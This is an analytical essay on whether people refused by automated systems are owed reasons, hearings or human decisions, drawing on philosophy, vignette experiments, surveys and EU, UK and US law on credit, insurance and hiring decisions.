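Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), finds a different failure of respect. Susienka argues that when someone receives a life sentence, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, a person who understands what this means for that particular life should make and communicate the decision. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, a form of recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are people. Software can't show this respect, however accurate it is, because it has no life of its own at risk and can't take responsibility. An employee who only passes on the software's answer doesn't show it either. A Cigna doctor who spent an average of 1.2 seconds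 on each refusal can't have thought much about what it meant for the patient.

Susienka also thinks that handing over these decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to sentence people in person must keep asking whether the law is just, and a society gets worse at answering such questions when it stops asking them.

Parts of this argument are less convincing for the roofer. Susienka relies mostly on existing relationships, such as a doctor's with a patient, and a reviewer at an insurance company has probably never met the roofer. Susienka also objects that statistical systems judge people by what happened to others like them, but a good surgeon does this too when estimating an operation's chance of success. If the reviewer agonised over the file for an hour and then sent the same letter, the roofer would know no more than he does now. Susienka claims a right to a human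 decision only in some high-stakes cases, would let the public decide which ones, and accepts that people who have suffered from biased officials may prefer a machine.

Dignity might thus require a human decision-maker, a reason or a hearing, and an insurer can provide any one of these without the others.

| How the insurer refuses the roofer | Does a person take responsibility? | Does he learn the reason? | Does he get a hearing? |
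|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor studies his file and refuses without comment | Yes | No | No |
| Software refuses and says that his smoking was decisive | No | Yes | No |
| Software asks for his side, takes it into account and refuses without comment | No | No | Yes |

The case for a hearing is strongest when the person knows something that isn't in the file. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) also describes a relational theory, in which a hearing matters for its own sake because it shows people that they count as equal members of society. But the roofer could not make good use of a hearing if he didn't know that smoking was the issue, and a sympathetic doctor who gave no reason would leave him just as unable to plan. Of the three, he therefore has the strongest claim to a reason, because it answers Mashaw's complaint and gives him back some control. For the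 dying patient, a person who takes responsibility and tells her so may matter more.

The arguments from control and dignity also differ on whether the reason has to be true. Metikoš and van Domselaar, who write about courts that use AI, point out that under a theory based purely on dignity, a plausible explanation can be acceptable even if it doesn't match how the software works, as long as it gives people something to discuss. For someone trying to regain control, a false explanation can be worse than none. If the insurer told the roofer that his weight was the problem, he might spend six months dieting and keep smoking. It also seems doubtful that an insurer respects him by giving a reason it has never checked.

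### The comparison with human decision-makers

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors argued that critics often hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. They point out that we rely on judges and committees without understanding how their brains work, and that judges' written reasons don't mention the mood or upbringing that may have influenced them. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that AI need only come with the sort of reasons people give one another, and that methods that approximate a model from the outside can supply those reasons.

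This is a good objection to anyone who demands a complete account of a model's inner workings. It is a weak objection to Vaassen's view, because he asks only which changes would reliably lead to a different result and would ask the same of a hiring committee. Vredenburgh would object just as much to a doctor who refused the roofer without giving a reason.

Human decisions are not always more transparent than automated ones. Vaassen notes that a committee can mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names without any member being aware of it. Its members could sincerely explain their decision and leave out what caused it. An auditor can test software for this bias by rerunning the same application under a different name, but a committee can't forget the first application and decide again.

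One advantage of human reasons is that the person who gives them can be held to them, however little anyone understands the brain. A doctor who writes that she refused the operation because the roofer smokes has come close to promising to approve it if he stops. If he stops and applies again, he can hold her to that, whatever else influenced her the first time. A language model's explanation doesn't commit the model to anything, and the model may refuse him again on other grounds. The insurer can make the commitment itself, and would then have a strong incentive to check that the explanation was true.

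### Judging decisions by their results

If the aim is to make people healthier, choosing a system that explains itself over one that is right more often can seem perverse. The ethicist Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could fully explain, and that giving up accuracy for explanations can leave illnesses undiagnosed. Some theories of fair procedure support this focus on results. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people have a right to the outcome the law entitles them to, and that a wrong outcome does them a moral harm. The roofer's policy didn't entitle him to the operation, so he has not suffered that harm.

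But neither the insurer nor its customers can tell in advance which refusals are correct. In Michigan, about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed turned out to be wrong. Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want every refusal explained, so that people with a good case know they have one. On this view, the insurer should explain its decision to the roofer mainly for the sake of other patients.

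Taylor doubts that institutions can supply the explanations people want. In a complex system, it may be impossible to identify which facts made the difference, and people often also want to know why those facts matter. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long record of borrowing, the applicant may ask why the record matters. It could indicate responsible borrowing or merely wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. Taylor compares asking software for such reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Getting them from the company instead would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of actuaries or bank managers.

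Taylor therefore proposes to judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or reduces social mobility, people can object without first finding out why it does so.

Parts of this argument are too pessimistic. Controlled tests can often show which facts determined the decision. The roofer's insurer also has its own reasons, because it chose the software and decided what chance of success was high enough. Taylor replies that companies usually keep such reasons secret, but a legislature could treat that secrecy as grounds for requiring more disclosure.

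Judging outcomes is still necessary because only a comparison of many cases would show, for example, that an insurer refuses back surgery more often to women than to men with the same chance of recovery. But the roofer would learn nothing about his cigarettes from a report that 97% of refusals were correct. Taylor admits that anyone developing the proposal would have to show how information about outcomes can protect a person's autonomy.

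Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that wanting good outcomes is itself usually a reason to require explanations, because people can still make inaccurate decisions with an accurate system. In one experiment the paper cites, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with an AI that was itself right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they usually kept their own answer. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with a more accurate AI did worse than those with a less accurate one because they made less effort.

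Explanations should help people to judge when to trust a system, and help the people affected to find its mistakes. If a system makes *m* mistakes and people get a share *c* of them corrected, then

mistakes that remain = m × (1 − c)

Suppose that an opaque system gets 50 of its 1,000 refusals wrong and patients get 20% of those corrected. That leaves 40 mistakes. A system that gives reasons might get 70 wrong, but if the reasons help patients get 60% of those corrected, only 28 remain. It would leave fewer mistakes than the opaque system as long as patients got more than 43% of its mistakes corrected.

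There is little evidence that explanations improve people's decisions. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments, showing people the most influential features or a counterfactual explanation barely helped. Buijsman thinks this is because these methods don't yet give people real understanding, and a few studies did find an improvement when the explanations were designed for the specific task. That is plausible, but it makes the argument depend partly on better explanations than most institutions now have. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produced better results, there would be no objection to it based on outcomes.

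### Criteria that nobody can state in advance

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz dispute that the value of informed self-advocacy establishes a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it). But for some decisions, nobody can write down the criteria beforehand and the decision-maker has to discover them, so reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy.

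An experienced surgeon may be good at recognising which patients will recover without being able to say how she does it. If a hospital insists on reasons that anyone can check, she may cite facts that weren't decisive, and her explanation will be unreliable. Or she may consider only what she can document, and her predictions will get worse. A model that has found thousands of faint patterns in past cases presents a similar problem. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that a general duty to give full explanations would make decisions systematically worse, so the interest in self-advocacy can't justify that duty alone. Where people do have a claim to a full explanation, the claim rests on legality, fairness or trust.

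The roofer would probably still get his explanation, but on different grounds. His policy is a contract, and he can't tell whether the insurer has kept to it without knowing how it applied the terms. Someone turned down for a job as a film director would have a much weaker claim to an explanation, since no studio could say in advance what makes a good director.

Vredenburgh considers a similar worry and suggests letting a complex system make decisions while simpler rules explain them. This keeps the complex system's accuracy, but the simpler rules may not be what decided a particular case, so it doesn't fully meet the demand for reliability. Vredenburgh's stricter view, that some high-stakes decisions should not use opaque procedures at all, avoids this problem but might make decisions less accurate. Some patients might then have operations that fail, or miss ones that would have worked.

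It is unclear how often this sacrifice is necessary. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. No sacrifice is needed when a readable model predicts just as well, though this is less likely for the decisions that Cordasco and Véliz have in mind. The two sides also disagree less than it first appears, because the right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends covers only institutions that people can't avoid, and allows more abstract explanations for jobs than for entitlements. Their main disagreement is therefore about important decisions that depend on judgment, such as hiring by large employers.

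Buijsman would avoid some of these conflicts by changing what the software does. In one design for health insurance, software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the others to an employee, who decides them without AI. The insurer still pays many of these, and every refusal comes from a person who can explain it. This would satisfy much of what Vredenburgh, Mashaw and Susienka ask for, but employees may be suspicious of any claim that the software didn't approve. They may also predict less accurately than the software, and could approve the roofer's operation while he still smokes.

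Buijsman's example from intensive care deals better with that problem. The software there suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help decide between them, rather than classifying patients as having sepsis or not. An insurer's software could similarly prompt a reviewer to find out whether the roofer smokes and how well his bones are likely to heal. The reviewer could then refuse the operation for a medical reason she understands, and put that reason in the letter.

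## What do experiments and surveys show about people's sense of control?

If the insurer's letter gives a reason, the roofer may think the decision was fairer, feel that the insurer treated him with more respect, and feel more in control of what happens next. The letter may also help him change the outcome, by giving up cigarettes. His feelings can improve even if the letter doesn't help him change the outcome, for example if a warmly worded letter wrongly gives his weight as the reason.

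Researchers have mostly measured how fair people feel decisions are, which takes only a short questionnaire. Most also use vignettes, which are invented cases that participants read and judge, so no participant actually loses a job or a loan.

### Feeling reduced to a percentage

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, an early study of how these decisions feel, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases, such as a bank refusing a loan or software passing over an employee for promotion. Several participants found the idea degrading. One, whose words gave the paper its title, objected that the software ignored a man's actual ability. Another said there was "no sense of negotiation", which is closer to a complaint about control. But one participant approved of a bank that refused a loan and told the applicant he would have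 got it if he had £2,000 more income or had asked for less.

The researchers then showed 325 people online a series of vignettes, with one style of explanation or none for each person. The style made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. Another 65 people saw four explanations for similar refusals of the same person, and rated those that only described a similar past customer lower than those that said what would have changed the result. A refused borrower normally gets only one letter, so she may not realize that a more useful explanation was possible.

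Dignity came up only in the interviews. The researchers had tried standard questions about personal treatment, but people found them hard to apply to a hypothetical decision by a computer, so the online questionnaires covered fairness and understanding instead.

In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) measured felt dignity. They asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine that their interview for a marketing job had gone badly. Either an AI chatbot or a human recruiter had done the interview and the selection. Half of the rejection letters explained that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, and the other half gave no reason. Participants then rated statements such as "I was treated with a high degree of respect and sincerity" from 1 to 5.

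| Who rejected the applicant | Reason given? | Respectful treatment | Fair outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| AI | Yes | 2.21 | 2.18 |
| Human recruiter | No | 2.06 | 2.18 |
| Human recruiter | Yes | 2.26 | 2.23 |

Giving a reason made the AI seem more respectful by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and it was rated slightly more respectful than a recruiter who gave no reason. But the reason would have done little to increase Huber's control over the next application, since nobody can gain 15 years of experience by then. All the groups' ratings were well below the midpoint of 3, perhaps because the story described an unpleasant interview.

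### Whether an appeal makes people feel in control

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring control. Its 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Versions of the story differed in whether Kim got an explanation, whether a human expert oversaw the process, and whether Kim could appeal.

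Explanations accounted for 22% of the variation in how participants rated the information Kim received, after the researchers set aside the effects of the other differences. The chance to appeal accounted for 14% of the variation in how fair the procedure seemed, while human oversight accounted for less than 1%.

The researchers also asked how much influence Kim had over the outcome, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.69 without an appeal and about −1.2 or −1.3 with one, depending on the kind of appeal. Participants believed an appeal made it easier to correct a mistake, but they still thought Kim had little influence. This analysis was exploratory, and people might answer differently about a refusal of their own. Still, it suggests a right of appeal can make a process seem fairer without making people feel they have much control over it.

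Of the 133 participants who saw no explanation, 115 said the bank should give a detailed one, and 34 said it should tell Kim what else to do.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 American jobseekers online and had each choose eight times between two invented hiring systems that would assess them. The systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one affected the choice.

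Participants were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision. Cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10% had about the same effect. The chance to have a human re-examine a rejection added about 16 points. An explanation and the option of human evaluation from the start each added about 13 points, and an independent check for bias added 7.

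People didn't care more about appeals when the system made more mistakes, as we would expect if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. This fits Mashaw's view that procedures also matter for people's self-respect. But Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work in such an unreliable system, or may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested.

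The preference for a human also depended little on whether the human could help the applicant. In one arrangement, the AI made suggestions and a human decided every case. In another, the AI screened applicants first and the human chose among those who passed, so the human couldn't help anyone the AI had wrongly rejected. Participants preferred the first arrangement by only 3 points, and the gap didn't grow when wrongful rejections became more common. An employer could therefore satisfy most of this preference without protecting the people its software rejects.

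The human in the loan vignette only oversaw the process, while the one in the hiring study made the decision, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about human involvement. A later vignette study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants saw a human working with AI as more capable and better-intentioned than AI alone.

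### When people prefer the machine

*For me or against me?* reports six experiments, with 2,794 participants in total, that found the opposite preference. In the vignettes, described in HKUST's *Bad News Seems Fairer When It Comes From AI* (2026), participants imagined that a colleague had taken credit for their work, or that they had caused an accident by mistake, and that a bonus or promotion was at stake. They thought a favorable decision was equally fair from a manager or an AI, but an unfavorable one was fairer from the AI, which they saw as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased reduced the difference.

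In another vignette study, *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, students judged grading by AI slightly fairer than grading by a teacher. In *Who is the fairest of them all?*, an older survey of a representative sample of 958 Dutch adults, most respondents assumed AI would decide more fairly than people.

In staff management, by contrast, people generally see algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones and trust them less. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, by Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, found this by combining 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Reactions also depend on the task. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, described in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people judged human and algorithmic decisions about work schedules similarly but thought algorithmic hiring was less fair and dehumanising.

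These results may be consistent. People could reasonably prefer a machine when they fear favouritism, as when a manager settles a dispute, and a human when they hope for personal attention, as when a recruiter might notice something good about an applicant that isn't on the form. But believing the AI was impartial may not make an employee any more able to change its decision.

### Empty reasons

Institutions can make people feel better about a refusal by giving a reason that explains nothing. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let someone go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when they heard no reason, and 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone using a photocopier. For a large job, 24% agreed with or without that reason. People seem to consider a reason more carefully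 when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed fictional refusal letters from public offices to 4,250 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. One letter refused a mother a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre. Depending on the version, the letter came from an official or an automated system, and it gave no reason, a general rule, a specific reason, or an empty reason, which said only that the office allocates places under the "applicable regulations".

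Across the vignettes, the empty reason raised perceived fairness by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale when an official had decided, and by 0.30 points when software had. A specific reason raised it by 0.82 points for the official and 1.22 points for the software. The empty reason therefore had almost half the effect of a specific one when an official decided, and about a quarter when software did. When an official turned a student down for a master's course, the empty reason raised perceived fairness about as much as a specific one.

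Specific reasons also closed most of the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions, from about 0.6 points with no reason to about 0.2. But the daycare letters show that how fair a decision feels is a poor guide to what a person can do about it. One version told the mother that the centres she had chosen were full. Another told her she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away. Participants thought the first letter was fairer, although the second is more useful to a parent who can travel.

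In 2022, Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne tested whether explanations helped 127 people predict the decisions of a simple app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Counterfactual explanations helped no more than ones that simply stated the cause, but people found the counterfactual ones more satisfying and trusted them more.

An agency that chose its letters by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with less useful letters, or with letters that explain nothing. It would learn more by asking people what they planned to do next and checking whether that would work. If half the patients in the roofer's position said they would lose weight, the insurer would know its letter had failed, however fair they thought it was.

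### People who live with the scores

Studies of people whose income or housing depends on a score are usually small, but they show what people do when they can't find out the rules. In 2015, Lee and her colleagues published interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. The drivers exchanged theories about how the apps assigned passengers, and some switched the app off in certain places to avoid trips they didn't want. They had some control because they could change what they did and see the result within minutes.

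Freelancers in a 2021 article by the organisational researcher Hatim Rahman had a harder time. Their platform had replaced its ordinary ratings with a score whose formula it kept secret, partly because the old ratings had become inflated. Some freelancers experimented to find out what raised the score, while others took less work through the platform so that the score had fewer chances to fall. Which they did depended on how much they needed the platform's income and whether their score had already dropped.

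Jobseekers often get too little feedback to test their theories about how hiring decisions are made. Lena Armstrong and Danaë Metaxa surveyed 448 computer science students about automated hiring. Getting a job was linked to personal referrals and higher family income, but not clearly to common tactics such as adding keywords to a CV or practising on free coding tests. The survey can't prove causation, but students without connections may be spending their time on tactics that don't work.

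People may even change how they describe themselves. In 12 studies published in 2025, Jonas Goergen and colleagues found that people who believed an AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions, because they assumed an AI would value this. If an employer's software actually gives higher scores for warmth, these applicants have hidden qualities that would have helped them.

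Fewer studies of this kind cover public services. For *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks interviewed homeless people in Los Angeles, where a score based on survey answers helped decide who got housing. One man had taken the survey three times and still had no home. He had concluded that people like him, who coped comparatively well, scored too low. He may have been right, but by that explanation he could raise his score only if his situation got worse or he lied.

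Scores can also affect how people feel about a job they keep. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* links evaluation by algorithm to lower job satisfaction, mainly through employees' sense that their employer treats them as less than human and much less through their workload. This is evidence about employees' sense of dignity in real jobs, but it is correlational, so unhappy employees may just be more likely to notice the algorithm.

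In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked participants what would help them challenge a decision. Besides a better explanation, participants wanted help making sense of the decision and contesting it, and they wanted to know who was responsible. Indiana's welfare caseworkers provided some of that help before the state removed them from the system.

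### What the public asks for

Representative surveys show that many people want a human to decide, or at least to be available. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 71% opposed employers using AI to make final hiring decisions and 7% favoured it. Fewer people, 41%, opposed using AI to review applications, while 28% favoured it. Two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

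Pew also asked the same people whether AI would do better or worse than humans at evaluating all applicants in the same way, and 47% said better while 15% said worse. Someone can believe that AI is more consistent and still not want it to decide, perhaps because consistency doesn't help an applicant with an unusual history.

A British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute gave 4,010 adults a list of things that might make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. Only laws and regulations were more popular, at 62%.

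Both surveys date from late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out, so opinions may have changed since. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to favor human review. Support might well be lower if people were asked whether they would wait three more weeks for a benefit so that an official could review every case.

### Missing evidence

The vignette experiments measure how people react within minutes of reading about a decision, but the loss of control that Vaassen and Vredenburgh describe would develop over years. A student might never train for a profession, or a claimant might stop applying after a third unexplained refusal. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after repeated failures they couldn't prevent. Long-term studies that test for it among people who are repeatedly rejected by opaque software are hard to find.

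Giving up is difficult to study because people who leave a platform or stop claiming a benefit also disappear from the records and interview samples. People who keep applying don't necessarily accept the system. Among the American jobseekers in the hiring experiment, 7.8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it. Most people who need a job can't rule out employers because of how they select applicants.

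There is also too little evidence comparing opaque software with equally opaque people. In the Austrian and German vignettes, participants rated humans who gave no reason as fairer than software that gave none, so part of the dislike of opaque AI must come from something other than missing information. But the researchers measured feelings about an invented refusal, so they could not test whether real people plan worse or give up sooner after an unexplained refusal from software than after one from an official.

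A benefits agency could test the effects of new software by choosing at random which offices get it first, while officials in the other offices go on sending the same kind of unexplained letters. Researchers could then follow refused claimants from both groups for two years and record who appealed, who applied again and who stopped claiming. They would also need to ask claimants what they had changed before applying again, and check with the agency whether those changes counted. If some offices in each group also sent specific reasons, the researchers could separate the effect of the software from the effect of not giving reasons.

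## What do laws now entitle people to know and contest?

An agency running that experiment could choose which claimants get specific reasons, but the law already requires many lenders to explain a refusal. How much they must explain depends on where the applicant lives and, in Europe, often on whether a person took part in the decision.

The woman the bank turned down for a car loan because of a stranger's missed payment is a good test case for these laws. She needs an explanation that reveals the mistake, and someone who can correct it and reconsider the loan.

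### When a score counts as a decision

In the European Union, a person challenging an automated decision would rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. Such decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

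Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision (Article 15(1)(h)). The company normally has a month to reply.

These rights left a gap when one company calculated a score and another refused the loan. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023), addressed this gap in *SCHUFA*. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the factors and their weights were a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions.

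On 7 December 2023, more than five years after OQ complained to the regulator, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If SCHUFA had been right, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition, which a company can breach even if nobody objects.

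The judgment leaves unclear how much a bank must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. A bank that overrode one low score in five might argue that it doesn't draw strongly on the score, and an applicant couldn't check how often the bank overrode low scores.

### What the explanation has to contain

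Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, doubted that it does before the regulation took effect. The regulation mentions such a right only in its preamble, which explains the articles but does not create rights by itself.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the question in favour of applicants. A mobile phone company had refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain personal details "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, yet the city authority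 enforcing the ruling decided that the company had complied.

CK sued again. The Vienna court hearing the case appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The CJEU required less than that. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the software worked and why it produced its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a complex formula doesn't meet this duty, because most people couldn't understand it. A company must still give an explanation when its model is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed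 the result.

A regulator or court must examine the disputed information and weigh each trade secret claim itself, so Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

Suppose the bank gives the woman with the car loan a counterfactual explanation. It could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, or with three more years in her job, but only the first explanation would point her to the mistake in her data. She would be safer asking for the data as well, because she would then find a missed payment she didn't recognise, and Article 16 would entitle her to have it corrected.

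Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, warns that explanations of AI decisions may calm people without helping them contest those decisions. Companies choose what to explain and have an interest in avoiding blame. Someone who can't examine the model can't check that choice. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation".

A company that must explain what it "actually applied" breaks the law if it invents an explanation, and the CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the rating it described to CK and the one used to refuse her. But the Vienna court had also asked whether an explanation must contain enough information for the person to check it, and the CJEU replied only that people may check whether their data are correct. CK may therefore be unable to tell whether the explanation she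 receives is true.

Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade-secret procedure to delay, since regulators and courts are already overloaded. CK's case supports this worry, because the CJEU sent her dispute back to Vienna more than five years after she won her first court ruling.

Keeping the workings of a credit score secret is partly a commercial choice. SCHUFA announced in 2025 that it would introduce a new score built from 12 criteria, which consumers could check for themselves. A lender that adopted a similar score would have much less to explain and could not easily choose convenient reasons for a decision without being noticed.

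### When an employee approves the result

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve what the software recommends. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence in April 2023, in a case about drivers' accounts that Uber had closed. It found that Uber had not shown that its reviewers knew enough to make a real difference, and that nobody had spoken to the drivers first.

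In related rulings on the same day, the court applied Article 22 to more ordinary decisions at Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. These included automated trip assignment and pricing, and Ola's use of drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". The companies could not withhold everything by citing trade secrets. A decision can evidently be significant even if each instance has only a small effect, as when a driver gets slightly worse trips every day.

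These rulings help most when people's cases get almost no human review. If a loan officer spends ten minutes on the file and then follows the score, a court may well accept that as a human decision.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a newer law, covers that case for loans. It was due to apply through national laws from 20 November 2026. Whenever a credit check *involves* automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision, the applicant can ask the lender's staff for a clear explanation, give her side and request a review of the refusal. The lender must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. These rights would give the woman almost everything she needs, but the reviewer could still fail to notice that the missed payment belongs to someone else.

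### The AI Act's right and its uncertain start

Job applicants and people claiming benefits can't use the credit directive. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was supposed to help them when software advises a human decision-maker. Someone who believes that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organization using the AI to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, public benefits and, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), evaluating creditworthiness.

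The EU has since postponed much of the Act. Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. It moved the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 86 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in a later chapter.

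A bank or employer has a good argument that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the part of the Act that has been postponed. An applicant could reply that the Act's annex already lists credit scoring, so it is already clear which systems Article 86 covers.

The second argument is harder to answer. Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems in use before the new date in December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Deployers count as operators, and every system that judges applicants today is already in use. Read literally, the Act therefore doesn't yet oblige any of these deployers to give explanations under Article 86, and a company that keeps its old software could go on refusing them well after 2027. Systems meant for public authorities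 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A court might read this exemption more narrowly, since lawmakers didn't change Article 86's starting date when they moved the others. Until one does, an applicant can write to the company citing Article 86, but the company may argue that it is exempt rather than answer. The Act's list of fines doesn't mention Article 86, although each country can set its own penalties. People can also complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account in its general supervision but doesn't have to decide their case.

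Article 86 is also limited to cases where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the woman would normally use the GDPR or the credit directive. It doesn't require the deployer to say what would have changed the result. Metikoš hopes the CJEU will interpret it more ambitiously than the GDPR and perhaps require models that people can read directly, though he admits this would be a radical change.

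In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The proposal would replace the prohibition with a list of cases in which companies may automate such decisions. A company could call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objects to giving up the prohibition.

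Member state governments seem to share some of that concern. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that their first compromise text had dropped the changes to Article 22. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, and Parliament should agree on its own in February 2027. The two sides must then negotiate a common text, so the Commission's wording could still return. For now, Article 22 has not changed since the CJEU decided *SCHUFA*.

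According to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the same proposal would make it easier for companies to refuse or charge for data requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Companies already have a similar power, so the effect depends largely on how broadly the final text defines such requests. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), the proposal is likely to weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Those rights can matter for contesting decisions, since Uber's drivers needed their data before they could argue about Article 22.

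### Britain's opposite starting point

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22, which covers automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now let software make significant decisions alone on almost any lawful ground, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as a person's health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

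The Act defines an automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which would probably include decisions that received only token human review, like those in the Amsterdam case. Ministers can add detail about what counts as meaningful.

This changes little for car loans, because the old exception for contracts usually allowed lenders to automate those decisions anyway. It matters more for employers and landlords, who previously had difficulty showing that they needed to make decisions by software alone.

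The woman could still ask a British bank for her data and for information about the logic of the decision. But British courts don't have to follow *SCHUFA* or *Dun & Bradstreet*, since both came after Brexit, so she might not get as full an explanation as the CJEU requires. Under older consumer credit law, if the bank refused her because of a credit bureau's data, it must tell her so and name the bureau, which would lead her to the stranger's missed payment. She could also complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if she accepts it.

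### Reasons without a review in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before most of them used software. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and the rules expressly bar lenders from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet their internal standards. An American bank therefore couldn't just send an email citing its "lending criteria". The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, with no exception for complex models.

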